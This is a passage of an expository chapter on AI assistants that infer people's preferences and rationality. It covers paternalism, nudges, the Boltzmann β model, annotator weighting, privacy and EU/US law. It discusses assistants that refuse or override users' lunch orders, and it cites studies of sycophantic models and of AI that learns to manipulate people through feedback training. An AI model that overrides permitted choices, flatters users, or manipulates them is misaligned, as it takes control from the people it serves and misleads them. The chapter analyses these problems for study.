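People may also adopt an assistant's judgement as their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which an AI system told users what they should do about spending, dating or gaming. The users asked its permission and often came to treat its verdicts as their own standards. Someone who does this is unlikely to complain that the system corrected them wrongly.

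People may leave even an obvious error uncorrected if fixing it is tiresome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when this took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

### Arguments about paternalism

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's freedom for their own good. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, describes Joel Feinberg's common distinction between soft paternalism, which prevents ill-informed or incompetent choices, and hard paternalism, which overrides voluntary ones. The distinction doesn't settle Sam's case. Replacing the doughnut is soft paternalism if buying it was an ill-informed or incompetent choice and hard paternalism if it was voluntary, and the tests for a mistake give conflicting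 answers about which it was.

Thaler and Sunstein defend *nudges*, which guide people's choices without removing any options. The standard example is an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards.
2. The way options are presented affects what people choose, and someone has to present them in some way.
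3. Whoever presents them can tell which way would leave people better off.
4. Anyone who disagrees can easily choose something else.
5. So the options should appear in the way that leaves people better off.

Infante and colleagues' objections to purified preferences count against the third premise, which is also the hardest for an assistant to meet. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects to the fourth because people enrolled by default must spend time on the opt-out form to get their full choice back. Opting out of one pension takes little time, but the time adds up if an assistant sets dozens of defaults a day.

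Defenders of nudging can reply with the second premise. If an assistant lists lunches, it must put one first, so it steers Sam whatever order it chooses. This is true, but it doesn't make every kind of steering acceptable. *Self++* (2026) reports that, in the debate over nudges, whether a nudge is manipulative depends less on framing being unavoidable than on how the nudge works and whether the person can see it. Unlike a cafeteria manager, an assistant can also ask Sam in advance which lunch to put first and explain the order whenever Sam wants to know.

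Another objection applies even if the assistant knows what is best. Choosing for yourself may be valuable apart from what you get, and an override takes that value away, so the better outcome has to make up for the loss. In the calculation at the start, if making the decision is worth 0.1 to Sam, the threshold below which the assistant should ask rises from $e = 0.4$ to $e = 0.5$. But the value of choosing differs between decisions and can be negative. Sam may want to choose a career but prefer not to have to choose napkins. The argument therefore supports letting Sam decide which decisions to delegate, rather than asking Sam about all of them.

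An assistant that prevents mistakes also prevents people from learning from them. Suppose Sam errs 45% of the time, so that asking Sam is worth 0.05 less per decision than acting alone, but 20 decisions of practice would reduce the error rate to 25%. The total loss during practice is 1. Afterwards, asking is worth 0.35 and acting alone is still worth 0.2, so the loss is made up within seven decisions. This argument for asking holds only if Sam finds out how the choices turned out and can get some wrong without serious harm. It gives no reason to let a toddler stop a car, and it is weak for cigarettes, because smoking makes the next choice harder.

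*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support people's control over their lives. An assistant loses 8 points for making an important decision for the user or pushing hard for one option. In a separate test of whether it encourages learning, it loses 7 points for handing over a complete solution. But someone who only wants lunch ordered would reasonably prefer an assistant with a lower score.

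### From a hint to a refusal

An assistant that suspects a mistake doesn't have to choose between obeying and overriding. The memory assistant described earlier chose between reminders and direct advice, and there are stronger measures too:

| Design | What happens when Sam wants a doughnut | What Sam must do if the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | It mentions that the salad bar is open. | Nothing |
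| Warning | It reminds Sam of the sluggish hour. | Read the warning and carry on |
| Delay | It places the order after ten minutes. | Wait |
| Default | It orders salad unless Sam changes the order. | Notice and change it |
| Refusal | It won't order the doughnut. | Buy one some other way |

A hint is the easiest option to ignore, but it helps only if Sam lacks the information. If Sam knows that the salad bar is open and gives in anyway, a delay may help more. A default can work on someone who isn't paying attention, but for the same reason, that person may not notice when the default is wrong.

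Arguing persuades people more often than hinting, even when the assistant is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants promoting incorrect answers persuaded people 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with a fixed hint. When people got no feedback on their answers, the assistant's earlier helpfulness made no difference. Sam rarely gets clear feedback on whether the salad was the better lunch, so Sam may not learn when to distrust the assistant.

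The wording of a warning also matters. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), on chatbots for patients, contrasts reminding someone of their goal to walk daily with telling them that they are failing their family if they skip their exercises. The reminder appeals to the person's stated aim, while the other message exploits guilt.

Delays also have drawbacks. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports that making people reason about a problem before they see an AI system's advice can reduce their reliance on bad advice, but often makes the system less pleasant to use. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which people skimmed if a system slowed them down too little and found it a burden if it slowed them down too much.

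Designers may also use delays alongside stricter measures rather than in place of them. Grossmann had members of the US public set rules for another person's gamble. The gambler could open up to 25 boxes worth \$20 each, but one of them would wipe out all the winnings. Most rule-makers thought the average gambler would open too many, and they could cap the number. They set the cap no higher when the gambler had a day to think. When rule-makers could require a day's wait, they used it in addition to the cap. Rule-makers tended to set the cap above the number they considered ideal, which left the gambler room to disagree.

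Explaining a refusal helps. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or redirected them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals about chatbots that refuse requests for emotional support. On average, respondents rated the long-term psychological effects of refusals as better than the short-term ones, but only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

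People also like to make the final decision themselves. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose an algorithm's recommendation over an equally accurate human's 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Their adjustments made the decisions less accurate.

### How people respond to being second-guessed

In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined situations such as planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected the plan in one of three styles. On seven-point scales, people rated a blunt correction 2.75 for threat to their freedom and 2.62 for persuasiveness. They found a polite suggestion less threatening (2.00) and more persuasive (3.44), but also unsurprising, and some called it boring. In the third style, the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip and then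 corrected itself. People found this about as threatening as the blunt version (2.83) and somewhat more persuasive (3.00).

In the dinner example, the imagined person had already decided to eat better, so the chatbot was supporting that decision. People might react more strongly to a polite suggestion that they break a fast.

People seem to dislike it when an assistant contradicts their views. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the same language model, one of them instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user pushed back, this version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for one told to agree as much as possible. Yet people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three in two studies, one in which 200 people discussed policy and another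 in which 198 got feedback on emails. It didn't change their opinions more often or lead to better emails, although people who discussed policy with it were more likely to lose confidence in their views than those who used the ordinary version.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found something similar in experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives. Participants trusted an AI system more, and were more willing to use it again, when it took their side. If developers train assistants on such ratings, the assistants will learn to serve impulses, because users give lower ratings even to warranted disagreement.

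Some users may accept more of an assistant's advice if it speaks up less often. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser told some participants that it would advise selectively, then stayed silent on a random subset of their decisions. Among these participants, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did get, apparently because they found it less of a burden to weigh against their own judgement. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so self-described experts who received it on every decision lost out by ignoring more of it. An assistant could therefore save its objections for the decisions that matter most to a confident user, but it shouldn't treat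 that confidence as evidence of a low $e$.

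## Unequal errors across people and groups

Suppose Nora and Leo share a household assistant, and each prefers a hot lunch to a cold one by 1. Nora's β is 2 and Leo's is 0.5, perhaps because Leo usually decides in a hurry. Nora therefore picks the hot lunch 88% of the time and Leo 62%. If the assistant assumes a β of 2 for both, it infers a value difference of

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P(\text{hot})}{P(\text{cold})},$$

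which is 1 for Nora and 0.25 for Leo. It records Leo's wish as a quarter as strong as Nora's.

The error does no harm if Nora and Leo order separately. But if the assistant divides ten hot lunches in proportion to how much it infers each of them wants one, Nora gets eight and Leo gets two. If only one is left and it goes to whoever seems to want it more, Nora always gets it. She would get it even if Leo wanted it three times as much as she did, because he would then pick hot lunches 82% of the time and the assistant would infer a value of 0.75, still lower than Nora's. Changing the shared β doesn't help, because the ratio between the inferred values stays the same. With a β of 0.5, for example, they are 4 and 1.

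### What fitting β to each person leaves open

To give Leo his own β, the assistant has to measure it separately, because his lunch choices reveal only the product of β and value. Suppose it measures β with a game on a fiddly touchscreen, where Leo's β is 0.5, but he orders lunch by voice, where his β is 2. He now picks hot lunches 88% of the time, so the assistant infers a value of 4 and gives him eight of the ten lunches. The assistant could instead rescale everyone's preferences to the same size, which would give each of them five, but someone who finds cold food painful to eat would then count no more than someone with a mild preference.

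Even the right β can give people unequal influence if the assistant fits one reward function to everybody's choices. Statisticians measure how much a choice reveals about a value difference Δ by its *Fisher information*, which in the Boltzmann model is

$$I = \beta^2 P(\text{hot})\,P(\text{cold}).$$

This is 0.42 for Nora and 0.059 for Leo, so about seven of Leo's choices count as much as one of Nora's. That is sensible if they want the same thing. But suppose Leo prefers cold lunches by 1, so that their wishes cancel out exactly. With equal numbers of choices from each, the best-fitting shared value is still 0.78 in favour of hot lunches.

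The assistant could avoid this by estimating each person's preference separately, using their own β, and giving the two estimates equal weight. It would need about seven times as many choices from Leo to estimate his preference as precisely as the other person's. *Partial pooling* needs less data because it pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and *PEBS* (2026) applies it to differences in how annotators use a 0–100 scale. However, partial pooling pulls the noisiest estimates most strongly, so an unusual preference is more likely to be lost if the person who has it chooses erratically.

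A system can also choose whom to ask. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, describe algorithms that decide when to ask and whom, given that people differ in reliability and cost. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the system knows everyone's β in advance. Such methods could leave out the less reliable people, but they don't have to, because those people's choices can be more informative. If the value difference between two options were 5, Nora would almost never pick the worse one, so her choices would reveal little about the size of the difference. One of Leo's choices would then carry almost 100 times as much information about it as one of hers.

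### When disagreement counts as noise

Many systems judge people's reliability by how often they agree with everyone else. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), all annotators start with equal weight and lose a fixed amount each time they vote against the weighted consensus. Annotators who often disagree have less influence on the next consensus, and their weight can fall to zero. This is reasonable for sorting product names, which usually have a correct category.

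*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a harsher rule for people labelling the political stance of Reddit posts. The researchers flagged as malicious any worker who matched the majority of other annotators less than 25% of the time, and removed that worker's labels. They had good reason to do this, having found prolific workers who labelled posts without reading them. But an agreement score can't distinguish a careless worker from one who reads the posts and consistently interprets them differently. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, adds that researchers who aim for high agreement have a reason to remove anyone who disagrees.

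*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* penalizes individual comparisons, so someone with mostly ordinary tastes loses influence only on the comparisons where their preferences are unusual, which may be the ones they care about most.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated the effect on a minority. They split 150 annotators into groups of about 80% and 20%, and had them label 500 items, with five labels per item. The groups agreed on some items and held opposite views on others, and annotators sometimes answered at random. Five standard methods, including majority voting, recovered the majority's views well, but they got worse at recovering the minority's views as the groups disagreed about more items.

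NUTMEG assumes that each group has its own right answer to each item, which its members give unless they answer carelessly. It recovered both groups' views, and its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method. Small groups still needed a lot of data. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15 labels.

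With real annotators, NUTMEG improved predictions of how different groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The method also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and people within a group can disagree.

### What pooled preferences leave out

A system can neglect a minority even if it doesn't estimate anyone's reliability. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

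Suppose reading about the grant leaves 80% of students worse off by 1 unit of value each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per student, but four in five comparisons go against it. The students' income is *hidden context*, meaning something that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input.

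Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with enough data, standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting score equal to the average probability that an option beats the others. This matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But in general, no method can recover that ranking from even an unlimited number of anonymous comparisons, because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. Ranking by Borda count also gives annotators a reason to answer strategically. For example, an annotator who likes answer A best and B almost as much can help A by ranking B last.

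Their own method estimates a range of values for each answer, and a wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The hidden context in this test was the annotators' instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method would help low-income students.

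### Differences measured in real data

The Pell Grant example is a prediction, and the minority in NUTMEG's main test was simulated. But Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied real groups, comparing seven reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups gave to 493 questions in American opinion surveys. The models matched some groups' opinions better than others' (p < 0.001), and the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

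The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were matched less well. People with incomes below \$30,000 were among the better matched, so we can't assume that a reward model will match poor people's views less well. The study measures agreement with survey answers and doesn't show whether the differences came from how the developers combined feedback.

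Demographic differences also vary with the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that annotators' backgrounds, especially their age, helped predict how toxic they considered a comment, but were only weakly related to their judgements of whether a chatbot's answers were safe. Some disagreement has other causes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, each labelled by only three annotators. It points out that a two-to-one split might reflect different values or just one person misreading the post. It hypothesises that majority voting hides similar disagreements in RLHF.

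Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some answers don't express a preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, and 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points even though the two requests meant the same thing. Treating every answer like these as a minority view would mean counting random clicks as preferences.

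When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half had given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering also made the group's verdicts stricter. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be very inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

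### A user who can't hold the cup level

An assistant may also be wrong about what a person can physically do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The user wants to keep the cup level but can't control the arm well enough, and spills some every time. A robot that assumes the user could have made any movement will infer that the user wanted to spill coffee.

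The robot uses the Boltzmann formula to compare the user's whole movement with all the movements it thinks the user could have made. Suppose the user's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. The robot considers two reward functions, one equal to the share of coffee spilled and the other to minus that share, with β = 5. If it thinks the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, the attempt has a probability of 0.20 if the user wants to spill and 0.02 if the user wants the cup level, so the odds are 12 to 1 that the user wants to spill. If it thinks spilling everything was the user's only alternative, the probabilities are 0.22 and 0.78, and the odds are 3.5 to 1 that the user wants the cup level.

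The robot can't just wait for the user to demonstrate everything they can do. If the only possible movements were tilting the cup and turning it over, someone with a β of 5 who was trying to keep it level would have at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore makes up the alternatives itself:

1. It records the user's movements.
2. It generates similar or simpler versions of each, by adding small random errors, using fewer joystick commands, or changing the commands less often.
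3. It treats the recorded and generated movements as everything the user could have done, and infers the reward from the formula.

When users always make the best movement they can, a robot that overestimates their abilities can provably become certain of the wrong reward, whereas one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. Freedman, Shah and Dragan advised overestimating instead, although in their own simulations, adding better options than the person really had led to worse results on average than leaving some out.

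In the user study, ten students with an average age of 22 gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The tasks were to put rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the robot's hand, to stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and to carry coffee with an arm that tilted the cup as it moved. The new method estimated the reward more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL, and the robot's resulting behaviour was closer to what the students wanted. The new method also did better than one that compared the students' movements only with randomly disturbed versions of them. The students rated it higher than both alternatives (p < 0.01).

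The researchers imposed all of these limitations, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for people with disabilities, who may compensate for a limitation in ways they have practised for years. The method can also mistake a deliberate movement for an error. If someone tilts the cup to pour the coffee, a robot that compares the movement only with clumsier ones may conclude that they were trying to keep it level.

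### Whose standard of rationality?

Systems can also misjudge people by applying a standard that doesn't suit them. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), 60 people judged computer-generated images by stating the probability that they would prefer one to another. The researchers excluded anyone whose probabilities for "A over B" and "B over A" added up to more than 1.1 for any pair, which left 29 people. The direction of the overall preferences was the same before and after, so the filter didn't obviously distort that result. But it discarded people's preferences about pictures because of how they handled probabilities, a skill that depends partly on schooling.

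Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) that psychologists had drawn general conclusions about human behaviour mostly from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are often unusual compared with the rest of humanity. If an assistant takes its list of biases from such studies, it may correct other people towards the habits of the American students who often took part in them.

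Poverty and danger can make sensible choices look impatient. Suppose someone takes \$100 now over \$110 next week. An assistant that assumes the \$110 is certain will infer that they discount the future steeply. But if there is a 20% chance that the money never arrives, the \$110 is worth only \$88 on average. Or the person may need \$100 today to avoid a \$30 late fee on the rent. In both cases, the assistant has mistaken a sensible response to circumstances for impatience, and if it locks the person's money away to protect them from temptation, it will make them worse off.

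Experimental evidence suggests that trust affects patience. In *Rational snacking* (2013), Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin offered young children a second marshmallow if they waited before eating the first. Children waited about 3 minutes on average if the experimenter had just broken a promise to them, and about 12 minutes if the experimenter had kept it. The study had only 28 children and didn't compare rich and poor families, so it supports the explanation but doesn't measure how much of the difference between income groups is due to trust.

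Culture can affect what people think a question means. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each annotator can answer consistently, so a consistency check won't reveal the difference. But a model with one reward for everyone will treat the less common reading as error.

Liu and colleagues provide a real example of such a model. They estimated β from the backgrounds of 1,500 annotators in many countries, using 42,306 comparisons of chatbot answers. The table shows how some characteristics changed the estimate, compared with a baseline group:

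| Annotator's characteristic | Change in estimated β |
|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 |
| Lives in the United States | +0.158 |
| Never married | +0.130 |
| Male | +0.053 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 |
| Religion recorded as "other" | −0.035 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 |

Liu and colleagues interpret these numbers as differences in rationality, but differences in taste could produce them too. Suppose Americans prefer short answers by 1 and everyone else by 0.5, and all of them choose equally reliably. A model that assumes everyone has the Americans' preference will estimate everyone else's β at half the Americans' value. The narrow confidence intervals around the estimates don't rule this out, because they were calculated on the assumption that everyone shares one reward.

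Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators' ratings of similar requests, without assuming a shared reward. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in how consistent people were. Both results could be right, since small effects can be statistically significant in a large dataset. Still, their finding is a reason to doubt that living in the United States makes people's answers more reliable.

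### Discounting someone's word

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape. Fricker argues that this wrongs people in their capacity as knowers, in addition to any practical harm.

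A system that lowers someone's β because of their religion or country seems open to the same objection. Two people could give identical answers with equal care, and one person's answers would count for less. This differs somewhat from Fricker's case, because an estimate from data needn't involve prejudice, and she doesn't count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice. But the objection is much stronger if unpopular tastes are counted as unreliability, or if nothing the person does can change the estimate. In some cases the minority's answers may deserve more weight. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) argues that when people judge whether a post is toxic, the group it targets may understand it better and have more at stake.

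Ignoring people's real limits also harms them. The robot that treated the coffee carrier's every movement as intended learned to spill coffee. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, overestimating people's reliability did more damage than underestimating it. If someone with memory loss orders a second dose of medicine because they have forgotten the first, an assistant that treats the order as fully reliable could poison them.

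Both arguments support relying on evidence about the individual person and situation. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot doesn't need to be told whether its user has a disability, because it works from the user's own movements. It accounts for the user's limitations when inferring what they want, without giving their wishes less weight. Similarly, an assistant that handles medicines could check when the last dose was taken before ordering another. It could do this for everyone, without estimating anyone's memory from their age or deciding whether they have the legal capacity to choose.

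## Privacy and consent when a system estimates someone's rationality

An assistant that estimates people's memory holds information that they may never have given to anyone. From Sam's lunch orders, it might estimate Sam's memory (how often Sam forgets that the salad bar is open), impulsivity (how little weight Sam gives to the next hour) and susceptibility to pressure (how much worse Sam chooses in a hurry).

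Ordinary records can also contain signs of illness. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (2020), Nicholas and colleagues linked the credit and medical records of more than 80,000 older Americans who lived alone. People later diagnosed with dementia began missing payments more often up to six years before their diagnosis. At that point the difference was tiny, 7.7% compared with 7.3%, so one can infer almost nothing about any one person from a missed payment. The link between planning depth and anxiety in Kim and colleagues' road-crossing task was also weak. But a system that combines many weak signals may infer more, and a lender can refuse someone a loan because of a guess about dementia, even if the guess is wrong.

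### Motives from screenshots

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that infers people's motives from screenshots of their computers. It works in three stages:

1. Language models turn the screenshots into factual observations, such as which app someone used and for what.
2. Another model groups each day's observations that recur or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can support several motives.
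3. The model does the same with the motives from different days, to find the ones that persist.

One participant often checked Instagram likes, rankings in coding competitions and other people's salaries. The system inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew he did all three but hadn't connected them. Another participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the system's conclusion about them.

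Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Statements of their inferred motives scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for the more factual statements of an earlier system. The motives scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72, p = 0.08). In a second study, 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. When the agent knew their motives, they rated its proposals as better at meeting their underlying needs (4.60 compared with 3.84 out of 7) and no less useful immediately.

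These ratings are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality description, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues compared the inferred motives with plainer statements about the same person, not with motives inferred for somebody else, so participants might have rated another person's motives just as highly.

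Some of the inferences were also wrong. The system treated one participant's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research, and he wondered whether he had a problem before deciding that he disagreed. It observed another participant only during her spring break, so some of its conclusions didn't fit the rest of her life.

Zhao and colleagues warn that others could use the technology for surveillance or persuasion, that acting on inferred needs can become paternalistic, and that people may dislike how much a machine can infer about them. They recommend explicit consent, control over what the system collects, and openness about how its inferences affect its behaviour. Their system discarded screenshots that showed sensitive web addresses, and used services that guaranteed private analysis or kept no data.

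### Why a seller can use the same estimate

Suppose a streaming service offers a free month and then charges 10 a month. A month of streaming is worth 4 to each customer, so everyone should cancel before the first payment. Let $c$ be the probability that a customer remembers to cancel before any given payment. The average number of payments is $(1-c)/c$, and the customer loses 6 on each one.

On average, a customer with $c = 0.9$ makes 0.11 payments and gains 3.3 because of the free month, while a more forgetful customer with $c = 0.2$ makes four payments and loses 20. The service earns 1.1 from the first customer and 40 from the second. An assistant with access to $c$ would remind the forgetful customer to cancel, but a seller could use the same information to target that customer with the offer.

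In general, both choose a situation $x$, such as the timing of an offer, and use the same model of how the person will respond:

$$\text{assistant: } \max_x E\big[r_{\text{person}}(a)\big], \qquad \text{seller: } \max_x E\big[r_{\text{seller}}(a)\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

The seller has an easier problem than the assistant because it only needs to predict that the customer will stay subscribed. To help, the assistant must know whether staying is a mistake or a real preference. Behaviour alone can't settle that, since the customer might value the service at 12 a month and be glad to keep it.

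### Documented uses and feared ones

Sellers have already paid for lists of people who are easy to persuade. In 2021, the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay \$150 million in a US Department of Justice case after admitting that employees had sold data on more than 30 million Americans to fraudsters. Many of the fraudsters' victims were elderly.

Insurers have used data about behaviour that people didn't know was being recorded. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that General Motors had collected details of people's driving, such as hard braking and speeding, without proper consent. The company sold this data to firms whose reports insurers used to set prices. Lenders have long used payment records to estimate how reliably people repay.

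Estimates of personality can also help advertisers. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz et al., 2017) matched advertisements to traits inferred from Facebook likes and reported up to 50% more purchases. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

None of these cases involved a fitted β or an estimate of how steeply someone discounts the future. So far, people only fear that insurers will charge customers more because their shopping suggests memory loss, or that lenders will time offers for moments of weak self-control. Both are possible with existing technology, though, and would be hard for outsiders to detect because each customer sees only one price or offer. In care, most uses are research prototypes, such as Zhao and colleagues' agent and the simulated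 memory assistant.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Nowak* (2017) that this includes opinions and assessments, so an estimate of Sam's impulsivity is Sam's personal data even though the assistant produced it. Producing it is also *profiling*, which the regulation defines as automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics, such as health, behaviour or reliability.

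Health data get stronger protection. Companies may not process them unless an exception applies, and for a shopping assistant the most likely exception is the person's explicit consent. This protection also extends to some inferences. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. Readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that publishing data from which people can deduce sensitive information counts as processing sensitive data.

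Two later judgments went further. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the sensitive information is correct or the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

An estimate that someone's memory is failing therefore seems clearly to count as health data. An estimate of impulsivity is less certain to count, since impulsivity can be a symptom of a disorder or just part of someone's character. The Court also hasn't said how weak an inference can be and still count. If any record that could suggest illness were health data, Sam's lunch orders and nearly everything else a shop records would be too.

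The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning should apply to a rationality estimate that a lender relied on, but choosing Sam's lunch probably doesn't have a significant enough effect.

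These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including a narrower definition of personal data. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that member states rejected the narrower definition in the position they agreed in October 2026. They supported letting companies use sensitive data in AI, with added safeguards. The permission would cover operating AI systems as well as developing them, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), so it could affect assistants that infer users' health. The existing rules apply until negotiations finish, and those can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

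### What the AI Act bans

Two bans in the EU's AI Act are directly relevant to exploiting people's biases. One prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The other prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

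The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. They also cover manipulation that nobody intended, such as when an AI system learns to manipulate people because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewarded it for doing so.

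The requirement of significant harm leaves a large gap in protection. Regulators can consider cumulative effects and how many people a practice affects, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. A loss of 20 on a forgotten subscription probably wouldn't qualify, even if a million people lost the same amount.

The second ban doesn't cover every vulnerability. The European Commission gives the example that it covers targeting older people with unnecessary insurance because their memory is failing. It doesn't cover targeting an equally forgetful 30-year-old who has no disability, or exploiting loneliness, which anyone can experience. The first ban might apply in those cases. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a specific individual when the manipulation is personalised.

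Manipulation for someone's own good may be allowed. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and conclude that the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. This is reasonable for smokers who want to quit, but the example doesn't require the chatbot to establish that they do. The same reasoning could be used to justify manipulating someone whose preference the chatbot had misread as a mistake.

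The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older consumer law, fills part of the gap because it has no threshold of significant harm. It protects consumers who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity if the trader could be expected to foresee a practice's effect on them. A trader who has estimated a customer's credulity would struggle to claim that they did not foresee this effect.

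Enforcement of the AI Act's bans was due to widen on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Amendments that received final approval in June postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Act treats credit scoring and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, so the stricter duties on data quality and human oversight don't yet bind the lenders and insurers most likely to want estimates of a person's rationality.

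### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers insurers, most healthcare providers and the firms that work for them, but not a company whose shopping assistant infers memory loss. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. To prove that a practice is unfair, it must show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

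Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that sells information about someone's character or personal characteristics for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs must generally let that person see and dispute it. The Act should cover a company that sells rationality estimates to lenders, but it doesn't usually cover a lender that makes its own estimates from its dealings with customers.

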